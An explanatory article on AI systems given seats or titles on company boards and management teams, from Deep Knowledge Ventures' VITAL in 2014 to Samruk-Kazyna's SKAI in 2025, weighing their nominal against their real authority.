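# AI Systems as Company Directors and Chief Executives

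## What do directors and chief executives decide, and when is their authority only nominal?

Since 2014, several companies have announced that a computer program sits on their board of directors, which governs a company and supervises its management. Others have given a program the title of chief executive, the officer who runs the company from day to day. Most company laws require a director to be a natural person (a human being), so the title alone is little evidence of what the program can do. Over the same period, human directors have started using artificial intelligence (AI) to read, analyse and test what they decide.

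In a press release, *First in the Region* (2025), Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent member of its board with voting rights. Such a program can vote only if its operator, meaning the people who supply its data and instructions and pass on its output, gives it the documents, asks it the question and submits its answer as a vote. A human director at another company might receive a proposal with a recommendation from a piece of software, have no time to look further, and vote as recommended. The software would then have determined her vote, even though nobody had announced its role and the minutes named only her.

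Software with no formal title has had this sort of influence. Google Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests Google's money, ran possible investments through an algorithm for years. The algorithm began as a tool for due diligence, the checks investors make before they buy. According to Axios' *Google Ventures shelves its algorithm* (2022), it later became a "stoplight system" that could effectively halt a deal.

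### Who decides what

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. Someone still has to make its decisions, and company law and the company's charter (its founding rules) set out who decides what.

Shareholders own the company but make few of its decisions. They elect the directors and vote on fundamental changes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives mergers and changes to the charter as examples, and adds matters in which the directors have a conflict of interest. The board makes most of the other large decisions, such as the strategy, the yearly budget and major purchases or loans. In most companies it also chooses the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the managers below make the rest, which are by far the most numerous, such as whom to hire, what to charge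 and which supplier to drop. Many directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year, while the chief executive works at the company every day.

Samruk-Kazyna has the same levels. The government is its only shareholder and, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, approves the development strategy, picks the directors, and approves the financial results and dividends. It also appoints the chairman of the Management Board, the fund's equivalent of a chief executive, so the board of directors does not choose the man it supervises. He sits on the board of directors but may not chair it or join its committees. The prime minister is its chairman. In 2025 the board of directors approved the fund's plan for 2026 to 2030 and its budget for 2026, and made decisions about bonds and about buying and selling stakes in other companies, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and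 its Committees*. The Management Board decides staffing levels, the organisational structure and other internal business, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Management Board and its Committees*.

### How a board reaches a decision

Directors decide as a group, and one director can decide alone only if the board has delegated the power to do so. Board decisions go through much the same stages in most companies.

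Suppose management wants to borrow money by issuing bonds. The chair puts the proposal on the board's agenda, usually with help from a company secretary, who looks after the board's procedure. Before the meeting, management sends directors board papers explaining why the company needs the money and what borrowing it will cost. The papers commonly include a draft of the decision management wants. A committee of a few directors may review the proposal first and recommend a position to the rest.

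At the meeting, the chair checks for a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for the decision to count. Directors question the managers, argue, and vote. A director with a personal interest in the matter, such as a stake in the bank that will sell the bonds, should not take part in the decision. At Samruk-Kazyna, such a member does not vote, and the minutes record this. The minutes are the official account of what the board decided, but they rarely show outsiders who persuaded whom.

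Whoever controls the agenda and the papers narrows the choice before anyone votes. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On joint stock companies* limits this power for shareholders' meetings, which follow a similar routine. It requires the agenda to be an exhaustive list of specific issues, bans catch-all items with wording such as "any other", and bars the meeting from deciding anything off the list. Shareholders must be able to see the papers at least ten days ahead, and the papers must contain enough information for a reasonable decision. The quorum is half of the voting shares.

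Boards make many decisions without an ordinary meeting. In an absentee ballot, each director receives the question and the papers and returns a vote by a set date. This is quick and suits routine business, but without a discussion, directors don't hear each other's doubts and tend to accept or reject the proposal as management drafted it.

Samruk-Kazyna's board works mostly this way. In 2025 it held 21 meetings, 16 of them absentee, and dealt with 79 matters, deciding by simple majority. In 2019 it had held ten meetings, four of them absentee, and dealt with 88 matters. The average fell from about nine matters per meeting to four, which Samruk-Kazyna interprets as a sign of more in-depth consideration. It may be right, since the three independent directors on the audit committee each took part in all 20 of its meetings that year, and some of the close reading presumably happens there. But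 voting on four matters by absentee ballot does not obviously involve deeper consideration than discussing nine at a meeting, and the number of in-person meetings fell slightly, from six to five.

### Directors, observers, advisers and officers

An announcement that an AI has "joined the board" can refer to several positions, and people held all of them long before software did.

A voting director takes part in the board's decisions and shares legal responsibility for them. An observer may attend and speak but has no vote. Boards use this role for people whose knowledge they want but whose approval they don't need. At the National Bank of Kazakhstan, the country's central bank, the director of internal audit sits with the directorate as a non-voting observer, according to the bank's *Composition of the Board of Directors (directorate)*. This makes sense because an auditor who voted would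 later have to check their own decisions.

A board asks an adviser for an opinion when it wants one, and may choose not to invite the adviser to meetings or share its papers. Officers are the senior managers, such as the chief executive or the head of finance, who act for the company between board meetings. They sign contracts and give staff their orders. One person can be both an officer and a director, as the head of Samruk-Kazyna is.

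The news agency Fergana has listed AI systems in several of these seats. VITAL, an algorithm at the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures, reportedly had a vote on investments. Aiden Insight is a non-voting observer at International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, and the American company Realbotix made a humanoid robot an adviser to its board. Only VITAL supposedly had the right to decide anything, but that doesn't establish how much influence each system had, because a board can ignore a fellow member or follow an observer's advice every time.

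### Authority on paper and control in fact

Nominal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, whether that right comes from the law, the company's rules or a title. Effective authority is actual control over the outcome, whoever holds the right. The distinction comes from Aghion and Tirole, who call the two formal and real authority and see a gap between them at every level of a large company. Shareholders have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions beneath them.

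Suppose a company's founder is also its chief executive, picked most of the directors, and knows the business far better than they do. She proposes to buy a smaller rival, and her staff write the board papers, including the price and forecasts. The directors have four days to read them and no other figures. They approve the purchase, as they approved the last six. The board had the right to refuse and will have to answer for the deal, but its authority was only nominal. The founder had effective authority because the board would have approved almost any purchase she proposed.

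Aghion and Tirole explain such behaviour by differences in knowledge, so the directors in this story need not be lazy or cowed. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little about the options may well pick something worse. If the two want roughly the same things, the superior will probably do better by approving the subordinate's choice. A superior who has researched the options chooses for herself.

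This also suggests that authority is likely to become nominal when a superior has too many matters to study each one, or when a decision is urgent. The same is true when ownership is spread among many people, because none of them gains much by stepping in. Timing matters too, and Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who take no interest in the annual report until the finished document arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it.

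Still, a long run of approvals is weak evidence that a board has lost control. The directors may have studied the plans and liked them. A founder who expects a refusal may also never bring a proposal, so the directors can shape the outcome without voting. And a right the board hasn't used for years, such as the right to dismiss the founder, can still matter because the directors could still use it. Effective authority is a matter of degree and varies by subject. For example, a board may approve every acquisition without scrutiny but set the founder's pay itself.

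Much of this also applies to a director who relies on software. She too receives a recommendation based on more material than she has read, and she too may sensibly sign. But a director who defers to a founder knows roughly what the founder's plans are. If she defers to software, control passes to the people who built and operate it, because the recommendation depends on their choices, and she may have no idea who they are. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko raised this issue about SKAI in an interview with Fergana. He said that people will write its prompts, the instructions it works from, and that the public will never learn how they framed them.

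Corporate targets for AI use can obscure whether managers' authority is real or nominal. Samruk-Kazyna's board used AI in 2025 to process information and prepare recommendations on the matters before it. The fund wants AI to be involved in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to its *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board*. It could reach that figure either with summaries that managers only skim or with recommendations that they never overrule.

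### Scoring algorithms and language models

The software behind these titles has changed a great deal. In 2014, VITAL was a program that recommended investments in life-science firms based on large amounts of data, according to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*. Silicon Republic's *I’m afraid I can’t invest in that, Dave* (2014) likewise described a series of algorithms for predicting which companies to back. A scoring algorithm of this type takes a set list of facts about each candidate, weighs them by a formula that its makers wrote or fitted to past cases, and produces a number or a ranking. Somebody then chooses the score a candidate needs for approval. The same facts give the same score each time, and with a simple formula a director can find out which facts raised or lowered it. But the program deals with only one question, so it cannot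 process a proposal to replace the company's auditor, for example, or vote on it.

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, has learned from an enormous quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. If given board papers and asked for advice, it will write a recommendation about the auditor as readily as about an investment. SKAI runs on such a model. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) reports that the system contains the fund's documents since 2008 and can generate recommendations and decisions on each agenda item. *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera) reports that the directors see a smiling young woman on a screen. This display is separate from the model that produces the text. By 2026 a language model can also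 search files, run calculations and send messages if its operator connects it to the necessary tools.

This breadth makes the output harder to predict and check. A language model's recommendation depends on how the operator words the question and which documents the operator includes. Two runs on the same papers may produce different recommendations, and fluent, confident prose can contain factual errors. A more capable program also doesn't necessarily have more control. Google Ventures' stoplight had a far narrower job than a language model has but could stop a deal, while a model that writes an opinion on every agenda item controls nothing if the directors don't read what it writes.

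## Which boards have given an algorithm a seat, and what could it do there?

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invests in treatments for age-related disease, was apparently the first company to announce that it had given an algorithm a board seat. On 13 May 2014 it named VITAL, short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences, as the sixth member of its board, with an equal vote on investments. Most of the companies that followed were more cautious, and made their software an observer or adviser or brought it into management meetings.

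### What VITAL calculated

VITAL used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases, to predict which life-science investments would succeed, according to Deep Knowledge Ventures' *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014). Business Insider reported that it examined each company's financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and earlier funding rounds. The first version covered only companies in regenerative medicine, which aims to repair or replace damaged tissue, and their suppliers, such as makers of laboratory equipment. VITAL's developer presented the suppliers as a safer way to invest in a risky field.

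The program may not have learned much from past cases. Andrew Garazha, an analyst at the developer, Aging Analytics, said that data on investment rounds, intellectual property and trial outcomes were not always available, so the programmers used fuzzy logic to estimate a company's chances. Fuzzy logic gives a statement such as "this company has strong patents" a degree of truth between 0 and 1, instead of treating it as either true or false. If a company's patents rate 0.8 and its trial results 0.3, a common rule for "and" takes the lower number, so "strong patents and good trial results" is true to a degree of 0.3. The method can handle incomplete data, but programmers often choose the scales and rules themselves. If VITAL's programmers did so, its recommendations depended a good deal on their judgement. The media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford later called this version of VITAL a "basic algorithm".

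Deep Knowledge Ventures did not explain in its announcement who would decide which of VITAL's scores counted as a yes, or who would enter its vote. The firm presented the equal vote as a sign of its ambitions, since the partners eventually wanted the software to allocate investments by itself. Charles Groome of the firm told Business Insider that, for the time being, VITAL was "not what you'd call AI". When a journalist asked the senior partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, whether several humans and a computer would sit around a table, he replied, "No, don't take it literally," according to Finextra's *VC firm appoints algorithm to the board* (2014).

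Groome also said that the goal "is actually to draw attention developing it as an independent decision maker", which seems to be missing a word. He may have been admitting that the firm was seeking publicity, or he may only have meant that it wanted people to notice its long-term plan.

VITAL had only a short track record. Aging Analytics acquired the software in March 2014 and licensed it to Deep Knowledge Ventures on 5 May, eight days before the announcement. The firm said it had already used VITAL to inform two investment decisions, one about InSilico Medicine, which used computers to look for new drugs, and one about its partner Pathway Pharmaceuticals, whose software helped to choose cancer treatments. Either the firm had access to VITAL before the licence, or it completed both analyses in little more than a week.

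### From an equal vote to a veto

In a 2017 interview with the newspaper *Nikkei*, reprinted as Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, Kaminskiy said that the firm treated VITAL as a board member "with observer status". This was a lesser title than he had given it three years earlier, but VITAL had more influence because the board had agreed to make no investment without its support.

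If the directors kept to that agreement, the program had more control as an observer than an equal vote would have given it. Five directors who wanted to invest could have outvoted a sixth member, but under this rule they still needed VITAL's support. It could block an investment but could not make the board buy anything. The directors could also have dropped the rule or asked someone to rerun the program with different data. Kaminskiy named no investment that VITAL had blocked.

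Alan Finkel, then Australia's chief scientist, told a conference of company directors in 2019 that VITAL could not legally be a director but was a "super director" with a veto, according to AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence*. That label overstates VITAL's role, since a director also votes on the budget, the strategy and the choice of chief executive. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, write that VITAL earned "actual voting rights", but they cite the interview in which Kaminskiy called it an observer.

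In 2014 the firm advertised VITAL as a tool for predicting success. By 2017 Kaminskiy said that his team had failed to find the patterns that make a company likely to succeed, but had found parameters that predicted failure well. VITAL used more than 50 parameters to assess risk. Software that can predict failure but not success is better suited to vetoing investments than to voting on them, because a lack of warning signs is a poor reason to invest in a company.

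In the same interview, Kaminskiy said VITAL had saved the fund from collapse by keeping its money out of "overhyped projects". BioWorld reported that, five years after the appointment, the firm said the program had made better decisions than its human colleagues.

The evidence for this is thin. About 96% of drugs fail clinical trials, according to the *Nikkei* interview. If a fund considers 100 companies, 96 of which will fail, and rejects half of them by tossing a coin, it will on average avoid 48 failures and miss two successes. To show that VITAL did better than a coin, the firm would have had to follow the companies it rejected as well as those it bought. Kaminskiy said in 2014 that he planned to compare the two groups, but he gave no results in 2017.

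The story of VITAL's origins also changed, from the firm licensing the program from Aging Analytics in the 2014 version to acquiring a team of data specialists who created it in the 2017 version. Kaminskiy also said VITAL's findings had led the fund to concentrate on longevity, though the 2014 announcement already described a fund focused on age-related disease. These discrepancies may just be loose retelling, but they make the rest of his account harder to rely on.

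Aging Analytics Agency, the company behind the 2014 licence, dissolved on 4 April 2017, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for AGING ANALYTICS AGENCY LTD*. That was five weeks before the *Nikkei* interview appeared. The fund could have kept using the software without its developer, and Kaminskiy promised a second version for later that year. In March 2019, Finkel said that VITAL was still on the board and that its successor was "waiting in the wings". By September, *Fortune* was reporting that the firm no longer used VITAL.

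### Software in management meetings

A company can bring software into its discussions without putting it on the board. Managers get their authority from the chief executive or the board, and under company law they are largely free to decide who or what joins their meetings.

In October 2016 Tieto, a Finnish IT company, appointed a program called Alicia T. to the leadership team of a unit it had set up that July to develop data services. Tieto's announcement, reproduced in Electronic Specifier's *AI appointed to the leadership of data-driven businesses unit*, called Alicia T. a full member of the team with the capacity to cast votes. The votes would concern the unit's business direction, according to Finextra's *Tieto appoints bot to leadership team*. Colleagues could ask the program questions through a conversational interface. The unit's own developers built both the program and the interface,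 so the unit would control the software that voted on its plans.

Tieto acknowledged that Alicia T. was a "basic construction" and described the program as an experiment, partly to test conversational software and partly to study how a team of people and a robot makes decisions. To learn much about such decisions, Tieto would have needed to record how the program voted and whether that changed anyone's mind, but it mentioned no plan to do so. A Tieto article about health data still linked to the announcement in February 2017 (Tieto, 2017), but it is unclear what happened to Alicia T. afterwards.

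Salesforce, an American maker of sales-management software, gave a forecasting program called Einstein Guidance a place in executive meetings but no vote. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, described the arrangement to Wall Street analysts in 2017, according to Business Insider's *How Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff uses artificial intelligence to end internal politics*. Every Monday, 20 or 30 senior executives discussed the quarter, and Benioff then consulted the program, which Salesforce had not yet released to customers. It estimated the quarter's results, showed where business was strong or weak, and sometimes identified an executive who needed attention.

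Benioff spoke as if Einstein had been listening, but the reporter thought this unlikely because Einstein worked from data stored in Salesforce's applications. Benioff called Einstein's place at the table "kind of an empty chair", according to International Business Times.

Meyer (2018) reported in *An AI Bot Named Einstein Critiques Salesforce Execs Every Week* that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, spoke about the company's AI system, Einstein, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018. He said Einstein had recently upset a European employee by forecasting that an executive would miss a target. CIO Dive opened its report by saying that Salesforce's board had become more familiar with Einstein, but the meetings where Einstein was used were of executives, not the board.

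Benioff complained that people at such meetings tell a chief executive what they want him to believe, and he valued Einstein as a check on them. Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior who knows more has less need to rubber-stamp proposals, so Einstein probably moved effective authority from the other executives to Benioff. He called the program unbiased because it used only data, but people enter much of the data in a sales system, and a salesperson who exaggerated a deal there could have distorted Einstein's output and so misled Benioff.

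In July 2025 Kirin Holdings, a Japanese drinks and pharmaceuticals group, began using a system called CoreMate in its Group Executive Committee, which consists of senior managers. Kirin Holdings' *Introducing an AI executive based on the KIRIN Digital Vision 2035* (2025) calls CoreMate an "AI executive" that supports the committee's decisions, and doesn't mention a vote. Kirin created 12 AI personalities from ten years of board and committee data, other internal documents and recent outside information. A screen in the meeting room shows the issues and opinions they produce. Kirin first said that these came from discussions among the personalities, but by May 2026 it described such discussions as a future plan. It expected to use CoreMate at more than 30 committee meetings a year.

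CoreMate may have more influence before a meeting than during it. Since September 2025, managers have been able to test proposals on the software before submitting them. They can drop whatever CoreMate criticises, and the committee then sees only the revised version. This gives the software some of the influence that comes with writing the board papers. Because its personalities draw on ten years of the company's records, they may steer managers towards proposals that past executives would have liked.

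Kirin has also tried to measure CoreMate's effects. Kirin Holdings' *AI Executive “CoreMate” Rolled Out to Group Operating Companies* (2026) compares meetings between August 2024 and March 2025 with those in the same months a year later, after CoreMate's arrival. The share of remarks that added a viewpoint or shifted the discussion rose to about 1.2 times its earlier level, and the share of discussion that took a medium- or long-term perspective rose to about 1.4 times.

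Kirin compared the same months in both years, so seasonal business such as the yearly budget probably doesn't explain the change. But it gave no starting figures and did not explain who classified the remarks or whether it counted CoreMate's own remarks. The committee may also have had different problems to discuss in the second year. Executives who talk more about the long term do not necessarily make better decisions about it.

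In April 2026 Kirin began introducing CoreMate at its operating companies, including Kirin Brewery and Kirin Beverage. Kirin expects the software to bring the group's priorities into these companies' meetings and send more detailed information back to the group's committee. Like Einstein, CoreMate may therefore mostly increase the power of senior leaders.

### Observers and advisers on boards

On 26 February 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings in a new non-voting role, "AI Observer" (IHC, 2024). Its tasks included analysing data, assessing risks, supporting strategic planning and monitoring ethics and compliance. G42, an Emirati AI company, was developing it with Microsoft. The product behind it, BoardNavigator, combines a company's own data with outside data on market trends, according to Axios'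 *AI shakes up corporate boards* (2024).

Aiden's first board meeting took place on 6 May 2024. The next day, IHC (2024) credited Aiden with ideas for raising revenue and a plan for cutting costs, but gave no details. In November, IHC (2024) published recommendations from Aiden to set up a task force to collect money owed to the company, document transactions more clearly, refinance expensive debt and use AI more widely. The recommendations also supported buying AED 1.8 billion (about $490 million) of IHC's own shares as part of a larger programme. Most of this advice would suit many large companies, and the wording suggests that the share purchases were already planned.

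In February 2025, IHC's chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said that senior executives had adopted and implemented Aiden's recommendations (IHC, 2025). He did not specify which ones, or whether the executives would have done the same without them. If they acted on advice they would not have thought of themselves, Aiden had some effective authority despite having no vote. If Aiden mostly repeated what management already wanted, it mainly gave management's plans a second endorsement in front of the board.

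IHC also changed Aiden's supplier but kept the name. By February 2025 it was attributing Aiden entirely to a developer called aleria and no longer mentioned G42 or Microsoft. Later that year it introduced Aiden Insight 2.0, which runs on computers on IHC's own premises and lets directors look up financial figures through a tool called AskIHC. When the name stays the same, directors might not think to reconsider how far to trust the system, as they could if a new person took the observer's seat.

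The new version's first recommendations included a stronger focus on AI and the use of aleria's products to integrate Aiden's insights into IHC's governance, according to IHC. As Aiden's supplier, aleria has a conflict of interest similar to that of a consultant who advises a board to buy more consulting, because it earns fees and helps to determine what the software recommends.

The United Arab Emirates announced a far larger plan on 20 June 2025. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that from January 2026 the country's National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and all boards of federal entities and government companies, The National (2025) reported. The system was to support these bodies' decisions and analyse them in real time, according to Dubai Protocol. The government had already tested it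 successfully with the Cabinet, according to Middle East AI News.

The plan's progress is unclear. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in one sentence as an advisory member of all these boards, but doesn't identify any board that has used it or any decision it has affected. In April 2026, the government added AI to the name of the Ministerial Development Council as part of a two-year move to AI that carries out tasks, according to Dubai Media Office.

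If the plan works as announced, one system will advise many boards, and its errors could spread more widely than a human adviser's. If its oil price forecast is wrong, for example, every state company might plan for the wrong price at once. Because the government owns these companies, their directors may also hesitate to reject advice from a system it installed.

Boards have continued to give AI systems smaller roles, usually as observers or advisers. According to Bana and Julka, the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales made Alice Ing a virtual adviser to its board in 2024. They also describe a pilot at Lloyds Banking Group, which they call the first company in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies to bring an AI system into its board's operations. Kazakhstan's SKAI is the recent exception, because its owner announced a vote for it. Fergana News reported that the Russian company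 Komanda.AI presented a "board" made up entirely of AI in 2025, but it advises outside companies and does not govern one.

### The appointments compared

| System and organisation | Title | Vote | Supplier | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, Deep Knowledge Ventures | Board member (2014), later "observer status" | Equal vote on investments, later a reported veto | Aging Analytics, under licence | No longer in use by September 2019 |
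| Alicia T., Tieto | Member of one unit's leadership team (2016) | Yes, on the unit's business direction | The unit's own developers | Unclear after February 2017 |
| Einstein, Salesforce | No formal title; consulted at weekly staff meetings (2017–2018) | No | Salesforce | Unclear after January 2018 |
| Aiden Insight, IHC | AI board observer (2024) | No | G42 with Microsoft, later aleria | Version 2.0 in 2025 |
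| National Artificial Intelligence System, United Arab Emirates | Advisory member of state boards (from January 2026) | None announced | The government | In place, according to the government |
| CoreMate, Kirin Holdings | "AI executive" (2025) | None announced | Kirin | At operating companies from April 2026 |

None of the six announcements mentions an entry in a company register. Five of the systems would not have had one, because a register of directors does not list observers, advisers or participants in management meetings. Only VITAL's original title implied that it was a director, and Finkel said the law did not allow it to be one.

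### Publicity or useful experiment?

Many people dismissed VITAL's appointment at the time. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, called it "publicity hype". Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, called it a gimmick, because directors have to talk to one another and VITAL could not. Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* suggested that the firm probably wanted media attention but might also have started a trend.

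Nearly all these organisations had something to gain from the attention. Aging Analytics used the VITAL announcement to promote an investment guide due out nine days later and to say that it expected to license the software to other funds. Tieto's unit sold data services, and Benioff praised Einstein to investors while Salesforce was selling products under the same name. IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls a business empire that includes both IHC and G42, according to *UAE’s biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* (Elbahrawy, 2024). G42 thus gained a prominent customer without persuading an outsider.

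Still, a company can advertise a tool and also find it useful. Kole (2024), in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, took both VITAL and Aiden seriously and was surprised that Aiden's appointment drew so little attention worldwide. Osborne's objection is also weaker now that language models can discuss board papers at length.

A better objection is that the software could do the same work without the title. Deep Knowledge Ventures could have required a favourable score before every investment and left VITAL off the board, much as Google Ventures did with its stoplight. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reported that by November 2026 boards were using AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy.

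A regular place in the meeting may still make an algorithm's output harder to ignore, which is an advantage only if the output is good. Managers can consult ordinary software when it suits them and keep quiet about results they dislike. Benioff asked for Einstein's forecast every Monday in front of the executives it concerned, so they could not leave it out of their reports. Kirin's screen also shows CoreMate's objections to the whole committee.

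Kirin could test whether CoreMate influences decisions by using it for a random half of the proposals that reach its committee. Before each discussion, the executives would write down how they expect to decide. If they changed their minds more often with the software than without it, CoreMate would probably be having an effect. Kirin would then have to follow the results for several years to learn whether the changes were improvements.

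## What happened when Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI a vote?

SKAI has a stronger claim to a board seat than VITAL or Aiden had, because the government of Kazakhstan, which chooses Samruk-Kazyna's directors as the fund's only shareholder, elected it on 26 September 2025. SKAI was still on the board in November 2026, although Kazakh company law limits board membership to natural persons. Samruk-Kazyna has published how many meetings SKAI took part in, but not how it voted.

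The day before the election, the government removed Kanat Sharlapayev, an economic aide to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. This left six directors, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI became the seventh. In December, the government elected another presidential official, Yerbolat Dossayev. He left in March 2026, and the government elected a third in April.

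The fund presented SKAI to Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. He had recently promised to make Kazakhstan a "digital country" within three years, and Polovinko told Fergana News that the appointment served both that goal and the president's long effort to reform the fund. IT specialists who spoke to Fergana dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt, though one thought such a system could be useful if its makers organised the data properly.

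### The model and its data

SKAI runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that Kazakhstan created the model with Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the AI company 01.ai. Its developers say it handles Kazakh better than ChatGPT and Gemini do. That would help with documents in Kazakh, but it doesn't show that the model can judge a bond issue.

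The fund says that SKAI has had "appropriate training" in addition to the upload of the fund's records since 2008. Training on a document changes the model itself, and the model may later reproduce the gist with errors and be unable to cite the page. If the operator instead stores the documents where the model can search them, a director can ask for the passage behind a recommendation and read it. The fund has not explained how much of SKAI's knowledge comes from each method.

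Seventeen years of board decisions should make SKAI good at spotting proposals that contradict earlier decisions. They are less useful for judging whether those decisions were wise, unless the operator also supplied their outcomes. A model that learns mainly from past approvals may also learn to approve similar proposals.

SKAI runs on computers owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, Kazakhtelecom's Al Farabium cluster is in Almaty and ranks 103rd among the world's supercomputers. But the fund's sustainability report states that SKAI's data "never leaves the Fund's premises". Both can be true only if the fund counts a subsidiary's computers as its own premises. This could matter because the board supervises Kazakhtelecom. If the board discussed selling the company, the confidential papers SKAI needed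 would be on the company's machines. The fund describes the system as a closed loop, which may keep Kazakhtelecom's staff out, but it hasn't published who has access.

### The first meeting

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The directors reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. When the chairman, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, brought up the fund's support for Kazakh manufacturers, SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion tenge in the same months of 2024 to 721 billion. SKAI also estimated that the year's purchases would far exceed the plan, partly because of an order for locomotives from a Kazakh manufacturer owned by the American company Wabtec.

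One of the fund's published figures for 2024 is almost certainly wrong. It reported 414 contracts with 516 producers that year, which is possible only if some producers shared a contract. For 2025 it reported 7,227 contracts with 497 producers. Somebody may have dropped a digit while writing the notice, or SKAI's output or data may have been wrong. If the 516 is correct, the number of suppliers fell from 516 to 497 while spending rose, which a director interested in supporting local industry might have wanted to discuss.

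In this exchange SKAI reported numbers, as a manager usually does at a board meeting. The account contains no example of SKAI questioning a proposal or arguing with another member. Human directors questioned the progress of projects, and the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, answered them. Management was instructed to do more for domestic producers, but the prime minister had already raised that subject, so the instruction is poor evidence that SKAI influenced anyone.

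According to Birchall, Zhakupov later said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting. But most of the items in the fund's account of the meeting were progress reports, on subjects such as a new gas pipeline and a campaign to plant about a million trees. When a board votes on such a report, it usually just confirms that it received the report. SKAI could therefore have voted on every item without helping to settle anything in dispute.

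### Six meetings and no published votes

Samruk-Kazyna counts SKAI as having taken part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The fund says only that members missed meetings "for objective reasons". The system may have failed, or its operator may not have returned a ballot in time.

The attendance table also shows that SKAI must have voted by absentee ballot at least once, or at least that the fund counted it as having done so. SKAI took part in six meetings, and the board held only five in person that year. The number of absentee meetings it took part in was probably higher than one, because the board met in person throughout the year and some of those meetings probably took place before SKAI's election. Three of the seven meetings came after Dossayev joined on 20 December, so the board made many of its decisions in the last days of the year.

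At the end of 2025, the board decided how to transfer a stake in a large industrial enterprise out of the fund's control as part of Kazakhstan's privatisation programme. SKAI was a member by then, but the fund has not published whether this was the meeting SKAI missed, or what SKAI recommended.

The annual report doesn't record how each director voted. It gives a total of 213 instructions issued during the year and mentions no dissent. There is therefore no public evidence that SKAI ever voted against a proposal, or that it always voted in favour. A long series of unanimous decisions would be normal for a state-owned company whose management settles disagreements before the meeting. SKAI might also have objected to a proposal beforehand and led management to change it, which wouldn't show up in the vote.

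SKAI's vote alone could rarely have mattered, because on a board of seven that decides by simple majority, one member changes the result only if the other six split evenly. Its written analysis could have more influence, because the directors may read it before they decide. The fund hasn't said whether the AI recommendations its board used in 2025 came from the same system that then voted on them.

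### Is SKAI an independent director?

Samruk-Kazyna announced SKAI as an independent member of its board. It also notified the stock exchange that the government had elected SKAI as an independent director, according to Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). Independent directors are meant to have no close ties to the company's managers or owners, so that they can check both.

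In its annual report for 2025, however, the fund names four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI as an ordinary member. The sustainability report also counts four independent directors on a board of eight, and the fund's website gives SKAI the same title as the annual report. The fund doesn't explain the change.

The lawyers may have had second thoughts, since the Kazakh rules on independent directors refer to a "person". The share of independent directors may also have been a problem, because the fund's governance code recommends that they make up no more than 60% of the board. In October 2025 the four human independent directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, and counting SKAI as a fifth would have raised the share to 71%.

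SKAI's independence depends on who operates it. A program has no shares in a supplier and no career to protect, but the people who write its instructions may have both. The fund did not name these people when it announced the appointment. If they work for management, managers control one member of the board that supervises them. That would be a particular problem when the board sets managers' bonuses or reviews a delayed project.

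The fund's plans could bring SKAI closer to management. SKAI is also the name of a group of AI assistants that Samruk-Kazyna is building for seven areas of its work, including procurement, finance, investments and risk management, and intends to combine into one. A related platform, SKAI Data, collects production figures from portfolio companies. If the board member becomes part of the same system, SKAI may help managers prepare an investment and then vote on whether to approve it, in which case the directors would not be getting an independent opinion.

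A separate system would avoid some of this, but it would still rely on data that come mostly from the fund's managers. Human directors have the same problem, but they can telephone a plant manager or notice that someone is avoiding a question. SKAI can do so only if its operator has equipped it to.

SKAI also has no seat on the board's committees. In 2025 the audit committee dealt with 51 matters, reviewing the fund's accounts, its risk reports and the work of its internal auditors. Software might be most useful for this sort of work, which involves a lot of reading. But only independent directors may join the committee, and SKAI does not have that title. The nomination and remuneration committee, which dealt with 13 matters, consists of the prime minister and two independent directors. Committee members may consult SKAI, but it has no formal role in their work.

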